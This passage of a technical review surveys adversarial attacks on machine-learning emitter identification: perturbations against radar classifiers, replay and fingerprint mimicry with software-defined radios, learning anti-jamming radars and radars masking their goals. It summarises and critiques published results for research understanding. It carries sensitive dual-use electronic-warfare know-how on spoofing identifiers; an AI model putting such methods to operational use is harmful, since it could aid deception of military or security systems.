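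The test covered only perturbations that had already worked in ideal conditions. Those from the new method kept working under every time shift and phase rotation tested, while the success rate of some older methods dropped to about 72%. Xing and colleagues then passed one type of altered jamming through a simulated matched filter, the stage at which a radar compares incoming signals with its own pulse. The strongest false target lost no power, but the average background rose by 5.8 decibels, almost fourfold. They consider this tolerable because radars commonly adjust their detection threshold to the surrounding noise. This is a little optimistic, since a higher threshold could hide the weaker false targets and an operator can look for an unexplained rise in the background.

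The researchers acknowledge two gaps between this attack and a real one. First, they have not transmitted anything, and their simulation leaves out echoes from terrain and frequency shifts from fast-moving platforms. Second, the method takes about 0.8 seconds to compute each perturbation, while a jammer may have to respond within microseconds. A jammer could prepare perturbations in advance for a radar that always sends the same pulse, but could hardly do so for one that keeps changing it.

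### How far a worst case reaches

Flowers and colleagues observe that an attacker would have to compromise the receiver's signal processing to gain direct access to a classifier's input. An enemy who could do that would have simpler ways to hide a radar. Experiments with direct access are useful mainly because they test the model alone. If a model withstands strong perturbations, weak ones from a distant transmitter are unlikely to cause errors, although a better method of attack could overturn that result. If a model's accuracy collapses at −30 decibels, the model has a real weakness, and its users depend on the enemy being unable to reach it.

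Whether an enemy could carry out these attacks in practice depends on the enemy's amplifier, the air, and the receiver's filters and processing, which may be unfamiliar to the enemy. Experiments with direct access to the model's input leave these factors out. Noise may be the smallest problem. When a signal is 20 decibels above the noise, a perturbation 30 decibels below the signal is ten decibels below the noise, but the noise largely cancels out in the model's score and the perturbation does not. Shifting, stretching or filtering the perturbation is more likely to spoil the attack, because the effect depends on each small change having the right sign in the right place. Settling the question requires transmitting the signal, which some groups have since done.

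The evidence is strongest for fingerprinting, where the differences between emitters are tiny, and weaker for recognising waveforms and jamming, where it comes from simulated signals. All the models in these studies take raw samples, spectrograms or pictures as input, and none identifies a radar's type from pulse descriptor words.

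## Attacks carried out with real transmitters

Few researchers have tested deceptive signals by transmitting them, and nearly all of those who did worked indoors with civilian radios a few metres apart. Several report high success rates, but part of that success is due to fingerprinting models that had learned features other than the transmitters' fingerprints. Such models also fail without an attack.

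### A fifth radio among four

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes an experiment with six software-defined radios of the same model, placed in a laboratory with no direct line of sight between them. Four were legitimate transmitters, one was the attacker and one was the receiver. Distances ranged up to 18 metres, and the attacker was about two metres from the receiver. The transmitters sent Wi-Fi-style frames with random contents. A convolutional network trained on raw I and Q samples learned to tell the transmitters apart, with a training accuracy of 99.95%. When the researchers moved the transmitters and recorded them again two hours later, accuracy dropped sharply, and the network mistook device four for device three 98.71% of the time.

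Consistent errors like this one worried the researchers more than scattered ones, because an outsider whose radio is always mistaken for the same legitimate device can gain access. In the first of their two attacks, the attacker recorded the legitimate transmitters while the receiver was collecting its training data, and later replayed the recordings. The paper reports a success rate of 95.96% overall and more than 95% for three of the four devices.

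This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from running the network on the attacker's recordings. The paper describes how the attacker made these recordings but doesn't describe transmitting them. They contain the legitimate transmitters' imperfections as captured by a second receiver. They lack the imperfections of the attacker's transmitter and the effects of a second trip through the air, the two things that should make replay difficult. The result therefore mostly shows how the network performs with a different receiver in a different place.

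The second attack was cruder, but it did use the attacker's own transmitter. The researchers retrained the network on frames with fixed contents, identical for all four devices. The attacker then sent the same frame without trying to copy any device's fingerprint, and the network identified it as device four 98.06% of the time. When the attacker sent frames with random contents instead, the network identified it as device three 48.03% of the time and as device four 37.68% of the time.

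These percentages show how predictably the network chose a name, not the attacker's chances of getting in. A four-way classifier without an "unknown" answer must name a legitimate device every time, so the attacker got in with every frame, fixed or random. The attacker also didn't choose to be identified as device four. Had it wanted to pass for device two, it would have succeeded with none of the fixed frames and 0.49% of the random ones. An enemy radar that always passes for the same other radar gains little unless the enemy wants to be taken for that radar.

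### What the network had learned

The researchers conclude that the network had learned the surroundings and the message pattern along with the hardware. A receiver that stays in one room receives most signals over the same few reflecting paths, whichever radio sends them. If an unfamiliar radio sends the familiar frame over these paths, much of the signal matches what the network learned, and the differences caused by the radio's hardware are too small to outweigh the match.

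The drop from 98.06% to 48.03% supports the part about message pattern, because the contents of the frame were the main change. The part about surroundings is less certain. The researchers measured the channels and found little correlation between them, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the attacker's path happened to resemble device four's. But a network that had learned only hardware differences could also have produced the 98.06%. If the attacker's radio was slightly more like device four than like the other three, a network that had to assign every signal to one of the four would label it device four almost every time. Moving the receiver to another room or trying several attacking radios would have helped to separate these explanations.

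Other work still makes the diagnosis plausible. In *Learning RF signatures with complex CNNs*, a set of slides on DARPA-funded research, Madhow (2020) warned that deep networks "cheat whenever they can". His group trained networks on ADS-B signals, the broadcasts in which aircraft report their identity and position. The networks tended to use the aircraft's address, which anybody can fake, instead of learning its transmitter's imperfections. Deleting the address did not help, because the networks reconstructed it from the rest of the message and its error-checking bits. Madhow considered it safest to use only the opening sequence, which is the same for every aircraft. On that sequence, a network identified 100 aircraft with 81.66% accuracy.

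### Why a confidence threshold rejected so little

In the six-radio experiment, accepting the network's answer only when it assigned that answer a probability of at least 0.95 stopped few of the attacker's frames. The paper's text gives rejection rates of 5.13% for the fixed frame and 21.19% for random frames, but its table has the two figures reversed.

The text is probably right, judging by the table's other numbers. Without the threshold, the network assigned 48.03% of the random frames to device three. With it, device three received 52.4% of the accepted frames. If the threshold had rejected only 5.13% of the frames, device three's share of all frames would have risen to 49.7%, which is impossible because a threshold can only remove frames. If it rejected 21.19%, the share would have fallen to 41.3%, which is possible. Assuming both results cover the same frames, the fixed frame passed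 the threshold about 95% of the time.

The threshold fails because the softmax probability only measures how far one emitter's score is ahead of the others. With four emitters, a score just over four points above the other three, if those are equal, gives a probability above 0.95, whether the scores are high or low. A signal that differs from all four legitimate devices can therefore still pass if it is much closer to one of them than to the rest. The researchers argue that no check on the network's output can fix this, and that designers need to separate the hardware's effects from everything else before the signal reaches the network.

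### Mimicry with off-the-shelf tools

Tyler, Fadul and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Adversarial Replay and Deep Learning-Driven Attacks on Specific Emitter Identification-based Security*, asked how easily an attacker could copy a fingerprint with standard software and radios. Their attacker used a USRP B210 (about $4,000) or a HackRF One (about $470) and tried to impersonate one of eight Wi-Fi adapters of the same model. It either replayed recordings or altered its own signals with a neural network. This was either an autoencoder trained to reproduce the victim's signals or a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters the attacker's signal while another is trained to distinguish the result from the victim's.

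Mimicry mostly failed in this test. With eight devices, guessing would confirm the attacker's claimed identity 12.5% of the time, and most attacks came close to that rate or fell below it. The highest rate, 32.65%, came from a plain replay with the B210. The paper defines the rate as acceptance as any authorised device, but that rate would be 100% for a classifier that cannot reject signals, so the figures make sense only as acceptance as the specific device the attacker claimed to be.

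Mimicry worked much better in a laboratory set up like a coffee shop, with three legitimate users and signals 10 to 12 decibels above the noise. Without mimicry, the network classified the B210 as user C 30.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. With the generative network, this rose to 89.45%. The HackRF passed as its chosen victim 71 to 77% of the time. Having fewer users makes guessing easier, but that can't explain the rise from 30% to 89%, and it is unclear why the two tests differed.

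Tyler and colleagues name three things that held the mimic back:

- **Decoys.** A decoy was a radio of the attacker's model with a different serial number, which the defenders added to the training data as an unauthorised device. At 30 decibels above the noise, one network trained this way rejected every attempt by the B210. But at 9 decibels, replays from the B210 still got past a classifier with hand-designed features 23.18% of the time, hardly less than the 24.23% without a decoy.
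- **Cheap hardware.** The HackRF stalled unless the researchers halved its sampling rate to 20 megahertz, so it missed some detail. It usually did worse than the B210, although in the coffee shop it was better at imitating user B.
- **Denoising.** The abstract lists a denoising network as a hindrance to the attacker, while the conclusion states that denoising did not reduce the attacker's success. The results are mixed enough to explain the confusion.

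Training on an enemy's unaltered signals helps a defender recognise its transmitter, but less once the enemy disguises it. When the defenders also tried this in the coffee shop, the network recognised the HackRF about 95% of the time without mimicry, but only 58 to 67% of the time with it.

*Replicating the Signature* describes a more capable mimic. It estimates eight imperfections in the victim's signal, such as its frequency offset, and builds a new signal with the same imperfections but a message of the attacker's choice. The attacker has no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. The researchers tested the attack on 31 Bluetooth boards. When they fed the signals directly to the classifier, it identified them as coming from the intended device more than 97% of the time with 12 devices enrolled, but only about 40 to 50% of the time with all 31. They then transmitted the signals over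 1.5 to 7 metres, and the success rate fell as the signal got weaker.

According to the same paper, earlier replay attacks had limited accuracy because the replaying radio adds its own imperfections. This fits the poor replay results in the eight-adapter test and is another reason to doubt the 95.96% figure. But an attacker can measure these imperfections and partly cancel them in advance. For example, the attacking radio shifted the frequency by about 870 hertz, and correcting this and other errors raised the success rate by up to 20%.

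The eight imperfections do not include distortion by the power amplifier. This omission hardly matters for Bluetooth, which keeps its amplitude constant, but it matters for radars because a radar pulse has to rise and fall, and much of a powerful amplifier's distortion may appear on those edges. A mimic would have to reproduce that distortion with a powerful amplifier of its own.

### Getting a perturbation through the air

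The adversarial perturbations in the previous section depended on each small change arriving in the right place with the right sign. In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a hardware platform called RAFA to find out how much of the effect of such perturbations survives transmission. They used it to attack FIRE, which predicts how the air will alter signals from a base station to a phone, and DLoc, which works out where a device is. Neither system identifies emitters, but the experiments are relevant here because any transmitted perturbation faces the same physical problems.

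The first problem is synchronisation, because RAFA sends its perturbation during someone else's transmission and its clock matches neither the sender's nor the receiver's. The perturbation arrives with an unknown delay and a phase that drifts relative to the legitimate signal. To allow for this, RAFA computes a perturbation that works across many random offsets, much as Xing and colleagues did in their simulation of jamming.

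The second problem is that the air changes the perturbation's amplitude and phase by different amounts at different frequencies. No single perturbation can withstand every possible change, so RAFA measures how the air alters the base station's regular broadcasts. Since the air affects signals the same way in both directions, RAFA can use these measurements to shape its own transmission.

Liu and colleagues tested RAFA against FIRE in a cluttered laboratory of 10 by 7 metres, with the legitimate device at 16 positions. RAFA lowered the quality of FIRE's predictions, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, by an average of 4.06 decibels from 17.8. Under the same limit, an ordinary universal perturbation, computed without regard to transmission, did no more harm than random noise (about 1.8 decibels compared with 1.9). In the LoRa study, by contrast, universal perturbations added directly to the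 network's input fooled it up to 90% of the time, while noise did almost nothing.

RAFA's perturbation was also fairly strong. Its power averaged just under 5% of the legitimate signal's, a PSR of about −13 decibels. That is nearly fifty times the power of a perturbation at −30 decibels.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure how much each contributed. The attack on FIRE lost 59.5% of its effect without knowledge of the attacker's channel, but only 7.5% without the allowance for poor synchronisation. The attack on DLoc, which combines signals from four routers, lost 73.4% of its effect without that allowance. The DLoc results come from a simulation with recorded data, because the researchers had no access to the robot used in the original experiment.

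An enemy would find the channel much harder to measure, because a radar warning receiver only listens and sends no broadcasts to measure it from. The receiver also moves. RAFA needed 13 seconds on average to compute a perturbation for FIRE, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers more than three kilometres in that time. These obstacles are greatest for an attacker who wants to disturb another transmitter's signal. A radar that adds a perturbation to its own pulses can synchronise the two without difficulty, and the air affects both alike. None of these experiments tested that simpler case with a real radar.

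### Fingerprints that fail without an attacker

In *Exposing the Fingerprint* (2020), Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues measured how well fingerprints last from one day to the next, with no attacker involved. They recorded more than seven terabytes of Wi-Fi signals from 20 software-defined radios with the same radio circuitry. When each radio had its own antenna, networks identified the radios almost perfectly on the day of training but did no better than guessing on any other day, because they had learned to recognise each radio's position in the room.

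The researchers then connected every radio in turn to the same antenna, which removed the differences in position. Accuracy was 83.45% on the day of training and 8.72% on another day (85% and 9% in the paper's abstract). When they sent the signals through a cable instead of over the air, the figures were 87.41% and 29.68%. The cable recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so changes in the radios or the receiver probably contributed to the loss too.

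A much larger dataset from DARPA gave a similar result. Accuracy on short slices of Wi-Fi signals fell from about 30% to 17% when researchers tested a network on signals from a different day than its training data, even after they had corrected for the estimated effects of the radio channel. Networks did much better on ADS-B signals, and one correctly attributed 77% of transmissions from 5,000 aircraft. Al-Shawabka and colleagues credit the simplicity of the signals and the lack of interference. But they took slices at random from whole transmissions, so Madhow's warning applies, and the network may have identified some aircraft by the addresses in their transmissions.

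An emitter can cause a network to misidentify it by changing frequency, which many radars do routinely. Gutiérrez del Arroyo Pérez (2022), in *Learning Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprints Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, scored models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Models trained on one frequency channel could fall from above 0.9 to below 0.05 when tested on another. Training on a selection of channels raised the average score across all channels from 0.657 to 0.957. This works only if the defender has recordings from enough of the channels the emitter uses.

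Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* that a change in the balance between direct and reflected signals made a system worse both at identifying an emitter and at checking whether a signal came from the claimed emitter.

In *IriSig-Spoof*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to distinguish forgeries sent by a software-defined radio from the genuine signals of Iridium communication satellites. Detectors trained on forgeries from one or two office settings were almost perfect in those settings, but in some others they rated forgeries as more genuine than the real signals, even though the forging radio and the receiver were the same. Adding a third training setting largely fixed this. An enemy could benefit from such a failure without computing anything, by transmitting from a place that the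 defender had not included in training.

This instability also makes deception harder for an enemy to plan. The networks' errors varied with the day, the room and the frequency, so a disguise that works in one test may not work a week later, and the enemy would rarely find out that it had failed.

### Better transmitters, fainter fingerprints

All these results depend on the hardware having a measurable fingerprint in the first place. Kulhandjian, Batz and colleagues, in *AI-based RF-Fingerprinting Framework and Implementation using Software-Defined Radios*, compared 14 radios of four models. They placed each radio about 30 centimetres from the receiver and ran one at a time, which left the air little chance to interfere. A network then had to distinguish radios of the same model from spectrograms:

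| Model, from low-end to high-end | Radios | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adalm-Pluto | 4 | 99.38% | 25% |
| USRP B205mini | 4 | 83.53% | 25% |
| USRP 2901 | 4 | 42.97% | 25% |
| USRP 2920 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The paper's conclusion gives the 43% figure for the USRP 2920, but the detailed results give it for the 2901. For the 2920, the network did no better than a coin toss. Kulhandjian and colleagues attribute the trend to better hardware having fewer flaws to detect.

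The trend is consistent with Wong and colleagues' view that military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint, but it is based on only two to four radios of each model. The researchers also aligned the transmitter and receiver frequencies before recording, which probably removed one of the most distinctive imperfections. Another method might have told the better radios apart.

If good transmitters really have such faint fingerprints, analysts may be unable to use SEI to follow an individual radar that has one, even if the enemy does not try to deceive them with a mimic or a perturbation.

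### From the laboratory to a distant radar

Fingerprinting can work on transmitters hundreds of kilometres away. Over 32 days, Guo and colleagues collected 5.17 million messages from all 66 operational Iridium satellites, which orbit about 780 kilometres up. They trained a network on the first seven days and tested it on the remaining 25. With standard corrections for amplitude, frequency and phase, it identified the right satellite 97.75% of the time, and its accuracy hardly varied from day to day. Without the corrections, its accuracy was 90.81%.

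This is far better than the indoor results, probably in part because a rooftop antenna with an open view of the sky receives few reflections. An aircraft that flies into a radar's beam may also have a clear line of sight, so the indoor results may overstate the damage done by transmission through the air. But some of the satellite accuracy may come from the message instead of the hardware. The messages contain the satellite's number in coded form, and Guo and colleagues kept that part of the signal in their experiments, although they argue that the coding leaves no fixed pattern for a network to recognise. They also used the same receiver throughout.

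White and colleagues' nearly perfect network became unreliable when the signal fell from 25 to 10 decibels above the noise. In free space, a receiver gets 15 decibels less power when it is 5.6 times as far from the emitter. A receiver that could only just fingerprint such an emitter reliably at 20 kilometres would therefore struggle by about 110 kilometres. A warning receiver in a radar's main beam usually gets a stronger signal, because the radar must transmit enough power for its echoes to make the return trip. An intelligence aircraft listening from far outside the beam does not have this advantage.

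White and colleagues produced this drop by adding artificial noise to their recordings, after discarding those less than 31 decibels above the noise. They did not vary the distance, so their results leave out the other effects of a long path. They point out that researchers have lacked public recordings of radars, while recordings of commercial communication devices are plentiful. This helps explain why the attacks in this section concern Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

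Differences between receivers may matter more than the distance. In the six-radio experiment, the network identified transmitters through the one receiver it had trained with. An air force has hundreds of receivers, each with its own imperfections, and an identifier has to work on all of them. This makes the defender's task harder, but an enemy who tunes a disguise to one captured receiver also can't be sure it will work against another.

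A military attacker can have better access to the transmitter it imitates than the attackers in these experiments, who had to record their victims from across a room. An enemy that wants one of its radars to pass for another of its own can record both at close range for as long as it likes, and perhaps even swap their parts. To imitate a civilian or foreign radar, it would depend on whatever signals it could intercept.

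## Emitters that use learning to change their behaviour

In the attacks described so far, a person or a program prepared the deceptive signal before sending it. An emitter that learns could instead try different signals during a mission and keep the ones that work. Researchers have studied such emitters for years, but mostly as a way to escape jamming and interference, and seldom to deceive a model that identifies them.

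### Rules, optimisation and learning

A radio that hops between frequencies, or a radar that staggers its pulse intervals, usually follows a rule that engineers set before the mission. The rule may include random numbers, but it does not change in response to the enemy. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fixed hopping as suited to an opponent whose behaviour stays the same.

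An emitter that adapts by optimisation measures its surroundings and calculates which setting best serves a goal its designers specified, such as finding the quietest band wide enough for its pulse. It makes the same choice whenever the measurements are the same.

An emitter that learns from its opponent also bases its choices on the results of earlier ones. If jamming followed whenever it used a certain frequency, it will use that frequency less. Two identical radars with different histories will behave differently, so an enemy who captured one and read its software would know how the other learns but not how it currently behaves.

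An analyst who sees a radar change frequency can't tell from the change alone which of these processes caused it. Calling the radar "cognitive" doesn't identify the process either, because the word is used in different ways. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, calls a radar cognitive if it pursues a goal as well as its limits allow, whereas *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) uses the word for a radar that learns from rewards (reinforcement learning).

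### The loop of a learning radar

The radar in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* uses the signals it receives to train its rule for choosing waveforms, then transmits its next waveform based on a prediction of what its surroundings will do. Several radars use this process to share frequencies with each other and with ordinary users. A civilian radar could do the same, so changes that look evasive are weak evidence of hostile intent.

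Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, worked through the loop for a radar under attack. (This is not the Liu who built RAFA.) Their simulated radar divides each pulse into sub-pulses and picks a frequency for each from a fixed list. The jammer detects the radar's frequency, which modern equipment can do within tens of nanoseconds, and answers with noise on a frequency of its choice. For each sub-pulse, the radar then compares its echo with everything else it received:

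$$\mathrm{SINR} = \frac{P_R}{P_0 + P_J\,\mathbb{1}(f_R = f_J)}$$

Here $P_R$, $P_0$ and $P_J$ are the powers of the echo, the noise and the jamming, and the last factor is 1 if the radar and the jammer used the same frequency and 0 otherwise. In one example, the radar uses the sequence 6, 14, 14, 22 megahertz and the jammer uses 6, 6, 14, 14, so the jammer hits the first and third sub-pulses. From the second sub-pulse on, this jammer copies the radar's previous frequency, so the radar can escape it by changing frequency at every sub-pulse.

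A learning radar has to discover this from results. It keeps a probability $x_n(a)$ for every possible sequence $a$, draws one, transmits it and converts the measured ratio into a cost $\ell$ between 0 (good enough to detect the target) and 1 (useless). It then lowers the probability of sequences that seem costly:

$$x_{n+1}(a) \propto x_n(a)\, e^{-\eta\,\hat{\ell}_n(a)}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the radar learns, and $\hat{\ell}_n(a)$ is its estimate of the loss that sequence $a$ would have given on pulse $n$. The radar has to estimate this because it observes only the loss of the sequence it transmitted. Three frequencies and four sub-pulses already give 81 sequences, and each pulse tests one of them. The standard remedy is to divide the observed loss by the probability of the sequence used and to enter zero for all the others. If the radar uses a sequence a tenth of the time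 and its loss is 0.5, each use counts as 5, which averages 0.5 over all pulses. The estimates are correct on average but vary widely from pulse to pulse, which slows learning.

Liu, Pu and colleagues speed up learning by building in knowledge of the jammer. Their first algorithm uses the set of actions the jammer can take, and the second models how the jammer's actions depend on recent events. For the first, they prove that the total extra loss, compared with the best fixed strategy, grows roughly as the square root of the number of pulses, so the guaranteed limit on the average extra loss per pulse halves when the number of pulses quadruples. In their simulations, both algorithms learned faster and resisted jamming better than reinforcement learning did.

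What such a radar learns depends on what its designers reward. Here the radar is penalised according to the quality of its echo. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) also rewards a radar for a clean echo and for avoiding the jammer's frequency, and gives it −100 when it is fully jammed. Neither radar is directly rewarded for being misidentified, but either could still learn to use signals that the enemy misidentifies if those signals happened to attract less jamming.

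### What disguise costs a radar

A radar can vary its frequency, power, pulse length, pulse interval, modulation within the pulse, beam direction and dwell time, but its task limits all of these. To separate two aircraft 15 metres apart in range, its pulse must cover about 10 megahertz of bandwidth. With a pulse interval of one millisecond, echoes from up to 150 kilometres away return before the next pulse. A radar that halved the interval to pass for another type would also halve that distance, unless it had another way to separate overlapping echoes. To measure speed, a radar usually compares the phase of successive echoes, so it has to hold its frequency for a burst of pulses. Transmitting less power makes a radar less conspicuous, but cutting the power to a sixteenth halves the range at which it can detect targets.

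Engineers describe how well a waveform measures distance and speed by its ambiguity function:

$$A(\tau, F) = \int s(t)\, s^*(t-\tau)\, e^{j2\pi F t}\, dt$$

This is the receiver's response to an echo of the signal $s$ when its estimate of the echo's delay is off by $\tau$ and its estimate of the Doppler shift (the change in frequency due to the target's motion) is off by $F$. For many tasks the ideal response is a single sharp peak where both errors are zero.

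Ziemann and Metzler (2024), in *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to design inconspicuous radar pulses. The network produces pulses of 1,024 samples, and a second network, the critic, learns to tell them from the communication signals in the background. The generating network also receives a sample of the current background so that it can match its pulses to it. The researchers first trained the two networks against each other and then added a penalty for pulses with a poor ambiguity function.

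The resulting pulses were up to 90% less detectable to a separately trained detector than traditional low-detectability waveforms, and they were also better for sensing. However, putting still more weight on sensing made them easier to detect. The test measured whether a detector could notice a single pulse, not whether it could identify the radar that sent it. A receiver that picked up such a signal every millisecond from the same direction would have more evidence to use.

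### Working out a radar's goal

If a radar's waveforms keep changing, an analyst might look for something that changes less, such as its goal. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) does this with a revealed-preference test, a method from economics. Economists can't see what shoppers want, but they can check whether any fixed set of preferences would explain what shoppers buy at different prices. In the radar version, the observer flies targets past the radar, and the targets' motion plays the role of prices.

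Krishnamurthy describes a radar that divides its time among several drones. The more precisely the radar can already predict a drone's movement, the larger the penalty for spending time on it. This encourages the radar to spend less time on drones that fly steadily and more on those that manoeuvre sharply, where it knows least. Each drone carries a detector that measures how much time the radar spends on it.

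Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are two drones and the radar can spend 12 in each round. In round 1, drone A manoeuvres and costs 1 per unit of time, while drone B flies steadily and costs 2. In round 2, they swap. Two radars, X and Y, respond as follows:

| Radar | Round | Time on A | Time on B | Cost | Cost of its choice from the other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
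| X | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 9 |

In round 1, Y's round 2 choice would have used 9 units of its limit, leaving 3 for extra time on either drone. If more time is always better, Y must prefer its round 1 choice. In round 2, it showed the opposite preference. No fixed goal can rank each choice above the other, so Y fails the test. X passes because neither of its choices was within its limit in the other round, so they don't conflict.

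With more rounds, the test also checks for longer cycles of preference. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if there are no cycles, some goal explains all the choices. But passing after only two rounds is weak evidence of a goal, because a radar that divided its budget at random would pass eight times in nine.

Once a radar has passed the test, the observer can narrow down what it will do next. If each unit of time on either drone uses 1 unit of X's budget of 10 in a third round, X must give each drone between 2 and 8 units of time to stay consistent with its earlier choices. Further rounds would narrow this range, and an enemy who can predict where a radar will look can plan its jamming around that.

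For this to work, the observer has to know how the radar tracks targets, because the prices depend on it, and has to measure the radar's responses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give a statistical version for noisy measurements. The test detects optimisation rather than learning, so a radar that is still trying out its options might fail it. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated target instead learns a pursuing radar's goal during the pursuit. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating what the other side has inferred about you. None of these methods would replace emitter identification, since radars of different types can have the same goal.

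### Hiding the goal

The 2019 study set aside the possibility that a radar notices the test and responds misleadingly. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) examines this possibility. Its radar deliberately chooses slightly worse responses, so that they are only just consistent with its true goal.

The example above shows why a radar can do this with little loss of performance. X's choices are the best possible for a radar whose performance is the sum of the square roots of the two times, which is one of the goals that Pattanayak and colleagues simulated. Its score is $\sqrt{8}+\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.24. Suppose X chose 6 and 3 instead of 8 and 2, and the reverse in round 2. Each choice would then use 15 in the other round instead of 18, exceeding the budget of 12 by half as much, and the score would drop by only 1.4%. If X gave both drones 4 units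 in both rounds, it would be on the edge of failing and would lose 5.7%. The first changes reduce the score least because small changes near the best choice hardly affect performance. But a radar that always chooses 4 and 4 no longer reacts to the drones.

Pattanayak and colleagues instead measured the distance from failure by how well the true goal fits the responses. In simulations of 50 rounds, they similarly found that small losses in performance hid the goal to a large extent. The size of the loss depended on the goal, and one of the two goals they compared for waveform choice needed changes about ten times smaller than the other. When they also gave the enemy noisy measurements and the radar put concealment above everything else, its responses became constant, as in the example.

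The enemy in these simulations doesn't know that the radar is hiding anything. If it suspected this, it could stop relying on the test. Masking also does not conceal the transmission, so a receiver can still detect the radar and perhaps recognise its hardware.

### Generating another emitter's signal

To hide its hardware too, an emitter has to change the signal itself. *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) proposed doing this with a generative adversarial network. In their 2020 version, *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, the attacker runs the generating network at its transmitter and the competing network at its own receiver. The generated signals reproduce the combined effects of the waveform, the path through the air and the hardware's imperfections, so the attacker doesn't have to measure each separately.

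With a single antenna, the generated signals passed as genuine 76.2% of the time, more often than random or replayed signals. The attacker doesn't need the defender's model because it uses its own receiver as a substitute for the defender's. The method's success therefore depends on how similar the two receivers' situations are. In Tyler and colleagues' tests with real radios, a generative network did very well in one set-up and poorly in another, which suggests that results can vary a lot.

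Defenders can use generated signals too. In *ReFormer*, Kaasaragadda and Kokalj-Filipovic (2025) trained a transformer to produce synthetic radio signals from prompts, to enlarge datasets that are expensive to collect. An identifier trained on more varied signals might be less likely to fail on unfamiliar ones.

### Simulations in which both sides learn

In *Stealth Signals*, Ali, Piran and Arslan (2025) simulated a transmitter trained to hide its signal from three to five detectors, or wardens, at once. They alternated between training the wardens to tell a transmission from noise and training the transmitter to make its signal look like noise to all of them while remaining readable to its intended receiver.

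In the military scenario, four wardens detected 7% of transmissions on average, compared with 18% when the transmitter simply added noise to its signal. But the false alarm rates were 6% and 12%, so in both cases a warden was only slightly more likely to raise the alarm when there was a signal than when there was none. Even the simple method therefore hid the transmission fairly well. The new method had a clearer advantage for the intended receiver, which made fewer than one error per thousand bits, compared with 10 to 30 with added noise.

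The simulation gives the transmitter an important advantage by letting it improve its signal using the gradients of the wardens' own networks, which a real enemy would not share. A new detector trained on the finished signals, like the one Ziemann and Metzler used, would be a harder test. The simulated movement is also at walking pace. The wardens decide only whether anyone is transmitting, which is a different problem from identifying the transmitter.

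Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, studied a task closer to identification. An eavesdropper's network received Wi-Fi signals from 30 devices and decided whether each signal came from one of five trusted devices. It was right about 88% of the time. The transmitter then disguised its fingerprint with a perturbation computed against the intended receiver's network, which cut the accuracy of an unprepared eavesdropper to as low as 30%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

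Yuan and Sahay next had the eavesdropper work from spectrograms instead of raw samples. The perturbations mostly changed the lowest or highest frequencies, while the eavesdropper's network relied mainly on those in the middle. When the eavesdropper's network had the same design as the receiver's, the switch nearly doubled the eavesdropper's accuracy under attack. When the design was different, the eavesdropper did almost as well as the receiver. But much of this result depends on the transmitter having no information about the spectrograms. With that information, it could compute a perturbation against them, and the eavesdropper would have to change its method again.

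These studies do not describe equipment in service. The learning radars and the masking radar exist in simulation, and Yuan and Sahay worked with civilian Wi-Fi signals. One of the designers of the inconspicuous pulses works at the US Army Research Laboratory and one of the masking researchers at Lockheed Martin, which shows military interest but is not evidence of a fielded radar that learns to deceive identifiers. Frequency changes by drones in Ukraine are not evidence of such a system either, because an operator or a fixed rule can produce them.

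### Does AI on both sides make deception easier?

An emitter that learns can keep searching until it finds a signal that the model misidentifies if it can observe or guess how the identifier responds, change what the identifier relies on, and do so faster than the other side updates its model. The model will then keep making that mistake until somebody retrains it.

A radar can observe a jammer's response, but jamming is only an indirect sign of identification. A jammer may stay silent because it has mistaken the radar for an airport's, or because its crew doesn't want to reveal their presence. The crew could also occasionally jam at random to confuse a radar that they suspect of learning. An intelligence aircraft that only listens gives no response, so the emitter has to guess, for example by designing its signals against a substitute model. The success of such attacks varies widely.

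Observable responses also have to be frequent. A radar needs about 200 trials of each waveform to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, one that draws jamming 80% of the time from one that draws it 90% of the time. If every pulse is a trial, a radar that sends a thousand pulses a second can complete all 400 in less than half a second. But equipment that has identified an emitter will probably keep that identification for a while, so each trial may take a whole encounter, and the radar may not have 400 encounters in a war.

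A software-defined radar can alter nearly everything in a pulse descriptor word, within the limits of its task, but it can't easily change its location or its amplifier. An identifier that combines several kinds of evidence therefore gives the emitter more to disguise at once. An identifier that relies on fingerprinting alone may be easier to evade, because a perturbation that hardly affects the radar's own task may be enough to hide a faint fingerprint.

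An emitter can act much faster than its opponent can update a model. The US Air Force aims to complete its most urgent updates within 24 hours, and in that time a radar with a pulse interval of one millisecond can send 86 million pulses. But a model doesn't need an update for every new signal if its training covered enough variation, and the emitter can't learn any faster than it gets useful responses. Equipment that retrains in flight might keep up, but it would be learning from signals that the enemy had chosen.

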